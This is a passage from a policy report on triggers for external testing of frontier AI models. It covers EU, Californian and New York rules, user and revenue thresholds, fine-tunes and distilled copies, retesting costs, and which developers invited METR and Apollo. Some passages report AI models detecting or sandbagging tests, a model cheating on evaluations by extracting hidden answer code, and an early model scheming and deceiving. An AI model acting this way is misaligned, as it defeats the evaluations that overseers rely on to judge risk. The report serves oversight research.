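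Weak elicitation is the best-documented cause. In *Project Naptime* (2024), Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, returned to a published hacking benchmark on which language models had done badly. The researchers let models reason at length, gave them a debugger and other tools that a human expert would use, and allowed repeated attempts. On one group of tasks, which involved a common memory error called a buffer overflow, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, so e in the formula above would have been 95 points. A screen with a threshold between those scores would have cleared the model under the original method and caught it under the new one.

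The same effect can appear after a screen, when users find better ways to work with a model. A company that screens a model only once, at release, will not notice it. This is why the Code of Practice's option of tying trigger points to new tools and higher inference limits is useful.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may then act more cautiously than they would in real use or deliberately do worse. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Models can probably spot short automated tests more easily than long, realistic ones, because short tests look less like real work. The problem also grows as models become more capable, so low scores are least reliable for the models that testers most need to examine.

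Benchmarks eventually become too easy. Once every new model passes a screening test, they all go to full evaluation and the test no longer helps testers choose among them. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks show how quickly this can happen. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed, so testers can no longer use that network to tell the two models apart.

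The same report also describes a sudden jump in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, had never compromised the hardest network. The two later models did so without human help, and both carried out original security research along the way. The institute had hardened the network and not planted any way in, but other conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical".

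A warning system that relies on the trend would miss a jump like this. Tracking complete break-ins would have given a score of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and an estimate of zero for r, the rate of improvement. The formula would then have put the line close to the worrying score, just before a model went far past it. Counting the stages of an attack that each model completed might have given more warning, because a model can get much further into a network without completing the break-in.

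Testers who screen every new model can still catch a sudden jump in capability. GPT-6 Astra would have scored high on almost any serious hacking test, and that score would have sent it to a full evaluation. But a jump leaves testers less time to prepare, and the company may already be using the model internally before anyone screens it. Testers therefore need to screen a model after each large change and before staff start using it widely, rather than at fixed intervals.

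Cost is now a weaker objection to running hard, realistic tests on many models. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the hardest network cost a median of $168. Building such a network takes skilled people a long time, but once it exists, testers can afford to use it on many models. The test could then screen models, and specialists could spend their time on those that succeed and those whose low scores look suspicious.

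## Should the number of users or the developer's size count?

A capability test shows what a model can do, but the harm a model causes also depends on how many people and systems use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists the number of commercial users as a possible trigger because it could identify models that many businesses depend on. Other rules use the developer's revenue or spending, which regulators can check before a model exists. Under the EU and Californian rules, neither kind of trigger automatically leads to an outside test.

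### A very capable model and a very popular one

A simple estimate of yearly harm multiplies the number of users by the chance of harm per user and the size of that harm. Suppose Model A is exceptionally good at hacking and has 2,000 users. Each user has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of using it for an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Model B is mediocre but has 300 million users, and its bad advice costs one user in 1,000 about $500 a year:

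Model A: 2,000 × 0.00001 × $10 billion = $200 million

Model B: 300 million × 0.001 × $500 = $150 million

These invented figures give similar totals for A and B, but a ranking by user count would put B far ahead, and a hacking test would not flag B at all. B causes steady losses that show up in complaints, so its developer can learn from them. A has about a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and otherwise does no damage, so waiting for evidence from ordinary use would be reckless. Because specialists are scarce, they should examine A first, before its release.

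The number of users matters most when a model is already capable. If new users were as likely to attack as existing ones, two million more would add $1 million to B's expected harm and $200 billion to A's.

The estimate treats each user separately, although they all share the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that attackers could exploit this shared dependence by hiding instructions in web pages that the model reads, or by planting malicious text in its training data. Systems across the economy might then fail together, even if the model had no dangerous abilities of its own. A count of users measures this risk only roughly, because a model that helps run a power grid could do great damage with few users.

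### The EU's reach criteria

The EU AI Act lists reach among the criteria the European Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

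Passing 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria and decide whether to designate it. Designation brings the same duties as passing the compute threshold, and those duties do not include an outside test.

The business criterion seems easy to meet because it refers to businesses that have access to the model, whether or not they use it. On a literal reading, a company with 10,000 European business customers would meet it on the day it added a new model to its service, however weak the model was.

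The Act is less clear on whether reach alone could justify a designation. One of its recitals treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact due to reach as alternatives. But the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and the provider of a popular but mediocre model could use that definition to challenge a designation.

### How to count users

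*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a model's reach by the number of people who interact with it directly. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot but excludes those who only read an article it wrote, because counting readers would include almost every internet user. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

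Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A model that slants its answers on a political question may shift each user's opinion only slightly, but across millions of users the effect on public debate could be large. Even a model far from the frontier can do this. They think such harms are less severe than the catastrophes that dangerous capabilities could cause, but are almost certainly happening already.

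Under the proposal, companies that offer a model would report each month how many people sent the model more than a minimum number of requests. Services that don't require registration would count internet addresses instead. Users are harder to count when a business connects its own software to a model, because that one customer may run an app with a million users. The business would therefore report its users too. This would count some people twice, but according to the study, the effect should be negligible.

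The authority would add up the reports for each model. According to the study, a sensible reporting threshold would probably be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach might count towards designation only when a model had millions of users. Because nobody yet knows how many people use each model, reporting would begin several months before the authority set the exact thresholds. The study does not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

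The proposal is practical, but designating a model may not lead to the right tests. Röttger and colleagues found that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice treated reach-related risks as secondary, although its general duties could cover bias. The final Code requires every signatory to consider four risks, of which only large-scale manipulation is close to their concern. Hacking and biology specialists could therefore spend time testing a popular but mediocre model and learn little from it.

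### Users arrive after release

The EU already uses a user count in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines. Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. These duties apply to the service and do not require an outside test of each model behind it.

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot that the European Commission has designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Creatives Unite's *Commission* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users over the six months to 31 March 2026. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August and gave OpenAI until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk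 rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

Nine months will therefore pass between the end of the count and the compliance deadline. OpenAI has replaced its leading model more than once within nine months. That delay is too long for choosing which model to test, though it may be tolerable for a service that keeps the same name and purpose for years. Monthly reports would shorten the delay, but a new model would still have no users to report before its release.

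A developer can sometimes predict roughly how many people a new model will affect, such as when it plans to make the model the default in a service with 159 million users. Based on the service's existing number of users, a rule could require a test before the switch.

For most other models, user numbers are more useful for deciding when to retest a model than for choosing which models to test before release. A regulator could, for example, ask for new tests each time a model's number of users grew tenfold. Testers could then study what users ask the model to do, which tools they connect to it and how they get around its safeguards.

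### Revenue thresholds

Regulators can apply a developer-size threshold much earlier. California's SB 53 reserves its most extensive duties for "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model above 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of such models must still publish basic information about each release but need not say whether outsiders evaluated it.

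The bill's sponsors raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. An earlier Assembly analysis said the 2030 date would have given the new auditing industry time to grow. New York made a similar change to its RAISE Act. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law uses California's $500 million revenue threshold instead.

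Revenue is easy to audit, and the threshold protects start-ups from duties they may be unable to afford. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building. *More on SB 53* points out that the figure covers the whole company's revenue, so a retailer that trained one large model could count as a large developer because of its retail sales. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would not count. A start-up whose revenue passed $500 million in March would also remain exempt until the following January.

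The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is meant to fix this by adding spending to the test. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version measured AI-related development spending over 36 months. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the bill's top tier would cover roughly five companies.

| Rule or proposal | Size of developer | What it leads to |
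|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Disclosure of any outside evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A yearly independent audit of compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |
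| Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Left open |

According to the summary, a laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from the audit, because the audit applies only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending criteria. But it would have to publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised version still relies on independent organisations for evaluation rather than having the government test models itself.

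### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for basing the trigger on the developer. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. Because the clause counts planned spending, a well-funded new laboratory would qualify before it had released anything.

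One argument for counting the developer's size is that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold at that level would have missed it, while a threshold based on developers' spending would have covered all of OpenAI's models, including o1-mini.

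Some risks also come from how a company works. An employee might sabotage its safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a powerful training method that the company failed to protect. Testing a single model would not reveal either weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if internal procedures fail. A drug's maker, by contrast, seldom does anything that makes the drug riskier after it leaves the factory.

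If finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A spending threshold avoids this problem because the developer's duties are the same regardless of its test results.

A company might try to evade the threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. A draft statute by Ball counts ownership of 25% of a company's voting interests as control. Their reply is convincing for the largest companies, which journalists and investors watch closely.

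Small firms with dangerous models are a more serious problem. The protein model ESM3 came from a start-up that would have been well below either a $500 million revenue threshold or a $1 billion spending threshold. Falling costs will probably produce more such cases. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the price of compute stays the same, matching a model that costs $300 million to train now would cost about $11 million in three years.

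Supporters of developer-based rules concede much of this. SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, though they think the largest developers would still need special scrutiny.

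Lawmakers could lower the thresholds later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any threshold tied to audits must be open to change, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, however, let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

With a developer threshold, testers would also need another rule to decide which of a company's models to examine in depth. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, but each may release many models and updates a year. The threshold is better suited to deciding which companies must open their records to auditors, host outside staff or report regularly on new abilities.

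Under a recent White House agreement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A list of named companies is simple and clear, but it leaves out new developers until somebody adds them. The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a listed company could miss the deadline without breaking the law.

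### Publishing a model's weights

A company that offers a model through its own service can count the users, block an attacker or withdraw the model. It loses all three options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them and run the model privately.

Download figures cannot replace a user count. A cloud company might download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while automated software might download it thousands of times without anyone using it. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads as a measure for this reason and because downloads do not show how many people in the EU use the model in a given month. They would have hosting companies report how many users the open models they serve have.

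Their method doesn't count individuals who run a model on their own hardware, who are probably too few to affect a threshold in the millions. Leaving them out makes sense for bias, which does most harm through widespread use. But they are the people who matter most for deliberate misuse, since an attacker has good reason to prefer a private copy that no company monitors.

Publication of a model's weights would be a better trigger for external testing than an estimate of how many users it will have. A developer knows in advance that it intends to publish the weights, and others can easily see whether it has. The test should come before publication, while the developer can still act on the findings. Testers should also remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as a capable attacker would.

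Current rules place few extra requirements on developers who publish a model's weights. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights brings the same duties as selling access to the model. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires an outside test simply because a developer plans to publish the weights. The American voluntary framework reportedly excludes open models altogether.

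There are good arguments against testing every open model. Developers publish far more models than testers could examine, and most are small or closely resemble existing ones. Publication also lets any researcher study a model's internal workings, which developers of closed models seldom allow. Delaying releases for testing would hurt universities and small companies that depend on open models, and would add little safety if the model was weak.

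A compute threshold or a capability screen could limit full testing to the open models most likely to be dangerous. The developer of such a model could first offer it through its own service for a few months and publish the weights later. Testers could then study how people use the model while the developer can still withdraw it.

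## When does an update, a fine-tune or a distilled copy count as a new model?

Companies keep changing their models after release. They train them further, connect them to new tools, let them use more computation on each task and distil them into cheaper versions. Other companies fine-tune the copies they can obtain. Testers cannot examine every version from scratch, but a test result from January may not accurately describe the version on sale in December.

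Under EU rules, whether a changed model legally counts as a new model helps determine who is responsible for it. Whether the change calls for a new risk assessment is a separate question, and a company may have to carry one out even if the law treats the model as the same one.

### Changes by the original developer

The European Commission's guidelines define a model broadly. A model starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Everything the provider then does to it, or has someone else do on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model, before and after release. The Commission chose this approach because developers distil, compress and merge models as they work, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

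The amount of later training by the original developer doesn't affect whether a model counts as new. If Meta spent another 3.8×10^25 FLOP on post-training Llama 3.1 405B, as much as the original training took, the result would still count as the same model. The guidelines also contain a compute test for new models, but the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that it applies only to modifications by other companies.

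Providers must still assess a model with systemic risk throughout its life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Treating every version as one model mainly reduces paperwork, because the provider can keep one set of documents up to date.

Older models also get a longer transition period, because the August 2027 deadline covers each model's entire lifecycle. A version released in late 2026 could therefore still benefit if it came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in July 2025. This is hard to justify on risk grounds, since the later version may be much more capable.

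### Changes by another company

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's answer is that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the line and a fine-tune costing 1% of the original compare as follows:

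One-third line: 3.8×10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3×10^25 FLOP

1% fine-tune: 3.8×10^25 × 0.01 = 3.8×10^23 FLOP

The fine-tune would have to be 33 times larger to reach the threshold of a third of the original compute. For a model of fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to data, so the fine-tune would need about a third of the original data, or 5.2 trillion tokens. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100 chip, that would cost about $14 million, compared with $430,000 for the 1% fine-tune. Many fine-tunes are far smaller than the 1% fine-tune. A business that adapted the model to its customer service with 10 million tokens would use only 2.4×10^19 FLOP.

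The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

If a company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for original models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

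| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One-third line | Fallback if the compute were unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 1.3×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6×10^25 | 2.2×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |

The fallback is stricter than the true line in all three cases, by a factor of 33 for DeepSeek-V3, so companies have a reason to find out how much compute went into the original. The fallback can also be too lenient. If the Commission designated a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as posing systemic risk, the true line would be 3.3×10^23 FLOP, but the fallback would be ten times higher.

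A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and meet the other safety duties. It needs outside evaluators only if it has signed the Code of Practice, and the Code allows exceptions. If the original model was a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties normally cover only documentation, copyright and training data for the modification.

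Modifications can also push an ordinary model into the systemic-risk class. Suppose another company trained DeepSeek-V3 further with 7×10^24 FLOP, which is more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines also count the compute used to train the weights a developer starts from, so the total would be 1.03×10^25 FLOP. This is just above the EU threshold, although neither company used that much itself.

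Below the one-third threshold, the original provider normally remains the only company with safety duties for the model. The Commission reasons that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This is demanding for a model with published weights, because the provider has to find out before release what other people could turn the model into. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets a similar expectation. Signatories must match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and test their safeguards against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning.

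The one-third line leaves some cases unclear. A fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards could significantly change the risk while using almost no compute. The guidelines' definition of a general-purpose model expressly allows exceptions above and below the compute figure, but the passage on modifications does not. That passage also does not explain how to count successive modifications that are each just under a third. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

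### What brings an updated model back

Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds up. The Code gives five examples:

- Further post-training, new tools or more inference compute have materially changed the model's abilities, its tendencies or what it has access to.
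- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better evaluation methods, or other developments, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.
- One of the conditions that the company listed in its report as undermining the justification has come about.

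Some of these can apply to a model that has not changed. A "similar" model can also belong to a competitor. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, other signatories with comparable models would have had reason to check whether their own reports were still valid.

To update the report, the company must repeat the full risk assessment, although it can keep any parts that are still appropriate. If it is deliberately changing the model, it must finish both the assessment and the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The company normally sends the new report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

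The Code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months. A company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities, tools and other affordances have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. It can also skip the update if the model counts as similarly safe or safer when compared with a reference model, for every risk the company has identified.

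The schedule helps guard against a series of small changes, none of which seems material by itself. The first exception covers only an unchanged model, so a flagship with several minor updates would normally return for review within six months. Cheaper models outside the company's most capable group have no such deadline and return only if the company decides that the justification for their safety has weakened.

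### Do outside evaluators have to return?

Outside evaluators do not have to return for every update, because the company can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. The Code's usual exceptions also apply.

Suppose evaluators tested whether a model could help with hacking or biological weapons before its release in January. In March, the company wants to let it run programs on remote computers. This new tool could make the model much better at hacking, so the old hacking results are no longer reliable. The company would normally need a new external test for that risk. If the tool didn't change how much the model could help with biological weapons, the earlier results for that risk could still apply.

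The company could also use the old version as the reference model for the new one, because the Code treats each version separately for comparisons. The exemption could then cover biological weapons but not hacking.

Companies do not have to test every customised version of a model. The Code focuses the risk assessment on versions that together account for the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A bank's fine-tuned chatbot would seldom need its own external evaluation.

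Whether an update gets a new outside evaluation depends on how the company judges the change. An evaluation would delay the update by about a month, but the company can release it immediately if it decides the change is immaterial. If that decision is wrong, the AI Office may receive no new report to alert it. Signatories must record their key risk decisions and provide the records on request, but officials first have to suspect that something is wrong.

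### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) uses a similar idea but imposes a weaker duty. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report is the same in both cases, so a large developer can release the modified version without any outside test as long as it discloses that there was none.

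The law leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to the developer. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. One company could use a rise in test scores, while another could consider only further training. The law does not specify whether a new tool or a higher limit on inference compute can count as a substantial modification. But a large developer must follow its own published framework, so the state could at least enforce a clear definition.

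New York has adopted the same wording. The bill that amended its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires reports on "substantially modified" versions and also leaves it to large developers to explain how they identify them. The state may later be more specific, because the amended law gives its financial regulator broad power to make rules. Cooley notes that California's law has no similar provision.

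Both states count later training towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so a developer that trained a model with 9.5×10^25 FLOP and then used another 6×10^24 on post-training would cross it. It is less clear whether the laws cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. Both define a frontier developer by the computing power that the "person" has used or intends to use, which suggests that a small fine-tune would not make a company a frontier developer. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

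New York's governor agreed with legislators to amend the original RAISE Act so that developers could describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. Her signing memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), sets out the agreement. The provision is realistic, since the original developer may know little about a modified copy, but the EU expects the original provider to anticipate the effects of small modifications.

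### Distilled copies

A distilled model can inherit abilities from a much larger one without inheriting its compute total. Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to write 100 billion tokens of private training text, then trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on it. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six:

Writing the text: 2 × (4.05×10^11) × 10^11 = 8.1×10^22 FLOP

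Training the new model: 6 × (8×10^9) × 10^11 = 4.8×10^21 FLOP

The compute that counts towards the EU's systemic-risk threshold is 8.6×10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the 10^25 FLOP required. This excludes the 3.8×10^25 FLOP used to train Llama. A model normally counts as general-purpose above a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and for this the Commission includes only the compute that directly updates the new model's parameters. The distilled model is therefore far below both thresholds. If the company had started from a model that someone else had already trained, the compute used to train that model would be added to the systemic-risk total.

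The result may differ if Meta did the distillation itself. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques a provider may use while developing a single "model", and allow that a parent and its distilled version may be the same model. The duties for the original could therefore cover Meta's own small copy but not an equally capable copy made by a rival. But if Meta gave the small model its own large pre-training run, that run would probably start a new lifecycle.

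The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendment removed this clause, and the Act's definition of a frontier model now depends only on the compute threshold.

The original clause would not have covered most cheap copies anyway. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.4×10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's entire training run. The law also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a start-up could have distilled a dangerous model without being covered. It defined distillation as supervised learning that produced a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a copy that kept only the original model's hacking skill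 might not have counted.

The clause would mainly have covered large developers' own distilled models. Even for those, the original law required a yearly independent audit of the company's compliance rather than an outside test of each model. The amendment also removed the audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### How much can a small change matter?

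OpenAI studied how malicious fine-tuning affects gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how an attacker might train such a model only to stop refusing dangerous requests, or also to become better at biology or hacking. To approximate the most sophisticated attackers, OpenAI used its most effective internal methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

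The training changed the model's refusals, improved its abilities in the target areas and largely preserved its capacity to reason. But according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" risk level for biological and chemical weapons or for cyber-attacks.

This is fairly reassuring evidence about gpt-oss-120b, because few attackers in 2025 had OpenAI's training methods. It is weaker evidence about later models, because the same gain that left this model below a dangerous level could push a stronger one over it. OpenAI also built the model, set the threshold and judged the result, so the study does not replace an external test. Outside testers could use a similar method on other open models.

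OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b with other open models. On most of its biology evaluations, at least one of them already scored at or near the same level, so the company thought the release was unlikely to have significantly advanced what open models could do. That argument is reasonable for a single release but would be risky as a permanent rule, because every new release could become the comparison for the next.

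The effect of added tools varies widely. In Google's Project Naptime, tools were part of the method that let models solve hacking tasks they had previously failed. OpenAI's researchers briefly tried scaffolding (extra software that helps a model plan and use tools) on gpt-oss and found it "minimally effective" for cybersecurity. The models and tasks were different, so the results do not conflict. They suggest that whether a model needs a full retest should depend on the measured effect of a new tool, not simply on whether a company has added one.

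The DistilBERT result mentioned earlier shows that a distilled copy's low compute total is weak evidence of low ability. But DistilBERT was a small language model that predates today's chatbots, so the result cannot show how well dangerous skills survive distillation. Whether the copy inherits the original's safeguards depends partly on which of the original's outputs the developer trains it on.

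Even a thorough test can become outdated when the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the results of a one-time effort to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because prompting and supporting software keep improving. This supports the Code's decision to list better evaluation methods as one reason for a new assessment.

### The cost of retesting

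Start from the earlier estimate that testing 15 new models for the Code's four main risks would occupy about five teams for a year. Now suppose each developer also updates its model every month:

| Policy | Outside evaluations | Teams needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Test at release only | 60 | 5 |
| Also retest every six months for all four risks | 180 | 15 |
| Also retest every update for all four risks | 780 | 65 |
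| Also retest one update in ten, for one risk each | 78 | 6.5 |

Retesting every update is unrealistic with the testers available today. It would also delay safety fixes, since a developer that found a flaw in its safeguards would have to wait for a full evaluation before releasing the repair. Selective retesting adds much less work, but the figure of one in ten is an assumption, and the policy's value depends on how well the selection method identifies the updates that need retesting.

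Quick automated tests could help with that choice. Hugging Face calculated that running a set of standard benchmarks costs roughly $4,400 per model. At that rate, screening all 180 updates would cost about $800,000. Harder tests would cost more, but companies could reuse the same ones after each update and compare the results.

Safeguards need a separate check, because an update can weaken them without making the model any more capable. Suppose a model used to comply with 1% of dangerous requests and an update raises this to 3%. Sending about 600 test requests to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 95% confidence level. This test can run automatically for every update. It would miss any new way around the safeguards that the requests don't cover, so specialists would have to search for one when an update changes how the safeguards work.

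## Which models have outside testers examined, and who chose them?

In most of the publicly documented external tests since the start of 2025, either a developer invited testers in before release or testers picked a model that anyone could already use. The published invitations come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the models tested without an invitation are mainly Chinese. The triggers in laws and company policies explain little of this pattern.

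### Invitations from developers

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks each as a partnership or as having "no company involvement". All 12 partnerships were with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three reports all concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The first partnership, on GPT-4 and an early Claude, shows that companies were inviting testers before the triggers in the EU's AI Act, the American state laws and President Biden's order existed.

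METR takes no payment for this work. It is funded mostly by donations, which cannot come from employees of frontier AI companies, though developers give it a lot of free model use. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. A developer therefore can't cut off METR's income, but it can still refuse METR access to an unreleased model.

Testers invited by a developer can get much better access than customers do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship of June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version without guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained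 the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. METR instead based its judgement that Sol could not fully automate AI research on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Anthropic had METR assess four models, three of them point releases, in less than four months of 2026. The assessments varied in depth. Before Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also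 ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access, half the time deemed appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice.

Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, also got 10 business days. METR (2026) used five tasks to study whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement on assessing AI research ability, which also covered Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. That agreement explains METR's involvement better than any trigger in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

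METR (2026) examined an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check. Its conclusions date from 23 September, 47 days before the release. Testing that early gives a company time to act on the findings, but the company may also change the model before releasing it.

METR compares new models with earlier ones, though apparently not to decide which to test. It had concluded from its evaluation of GPT-5 that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to be dangerous. When OpenAI brought METR in to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, found no worrying change in the model's design, training incentives or tools, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. Under the EU's exemption, a developer could have used a similar argument to skip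 the test.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, also depends on developers for access to unreleased models. In 2025 Anthropic gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo advised against releasing that version because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released it in May. Later that year OpenAI had Apollo test GPT-5 for deception. Each company decided whether to invite Apollo, which version to provide and what to do about the result.

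Developers also choose among testers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic named METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Accenture has a broader commercial interest in AI than METR does, because it helps businesses and governments adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. The announcement also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

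### How the government testers choose

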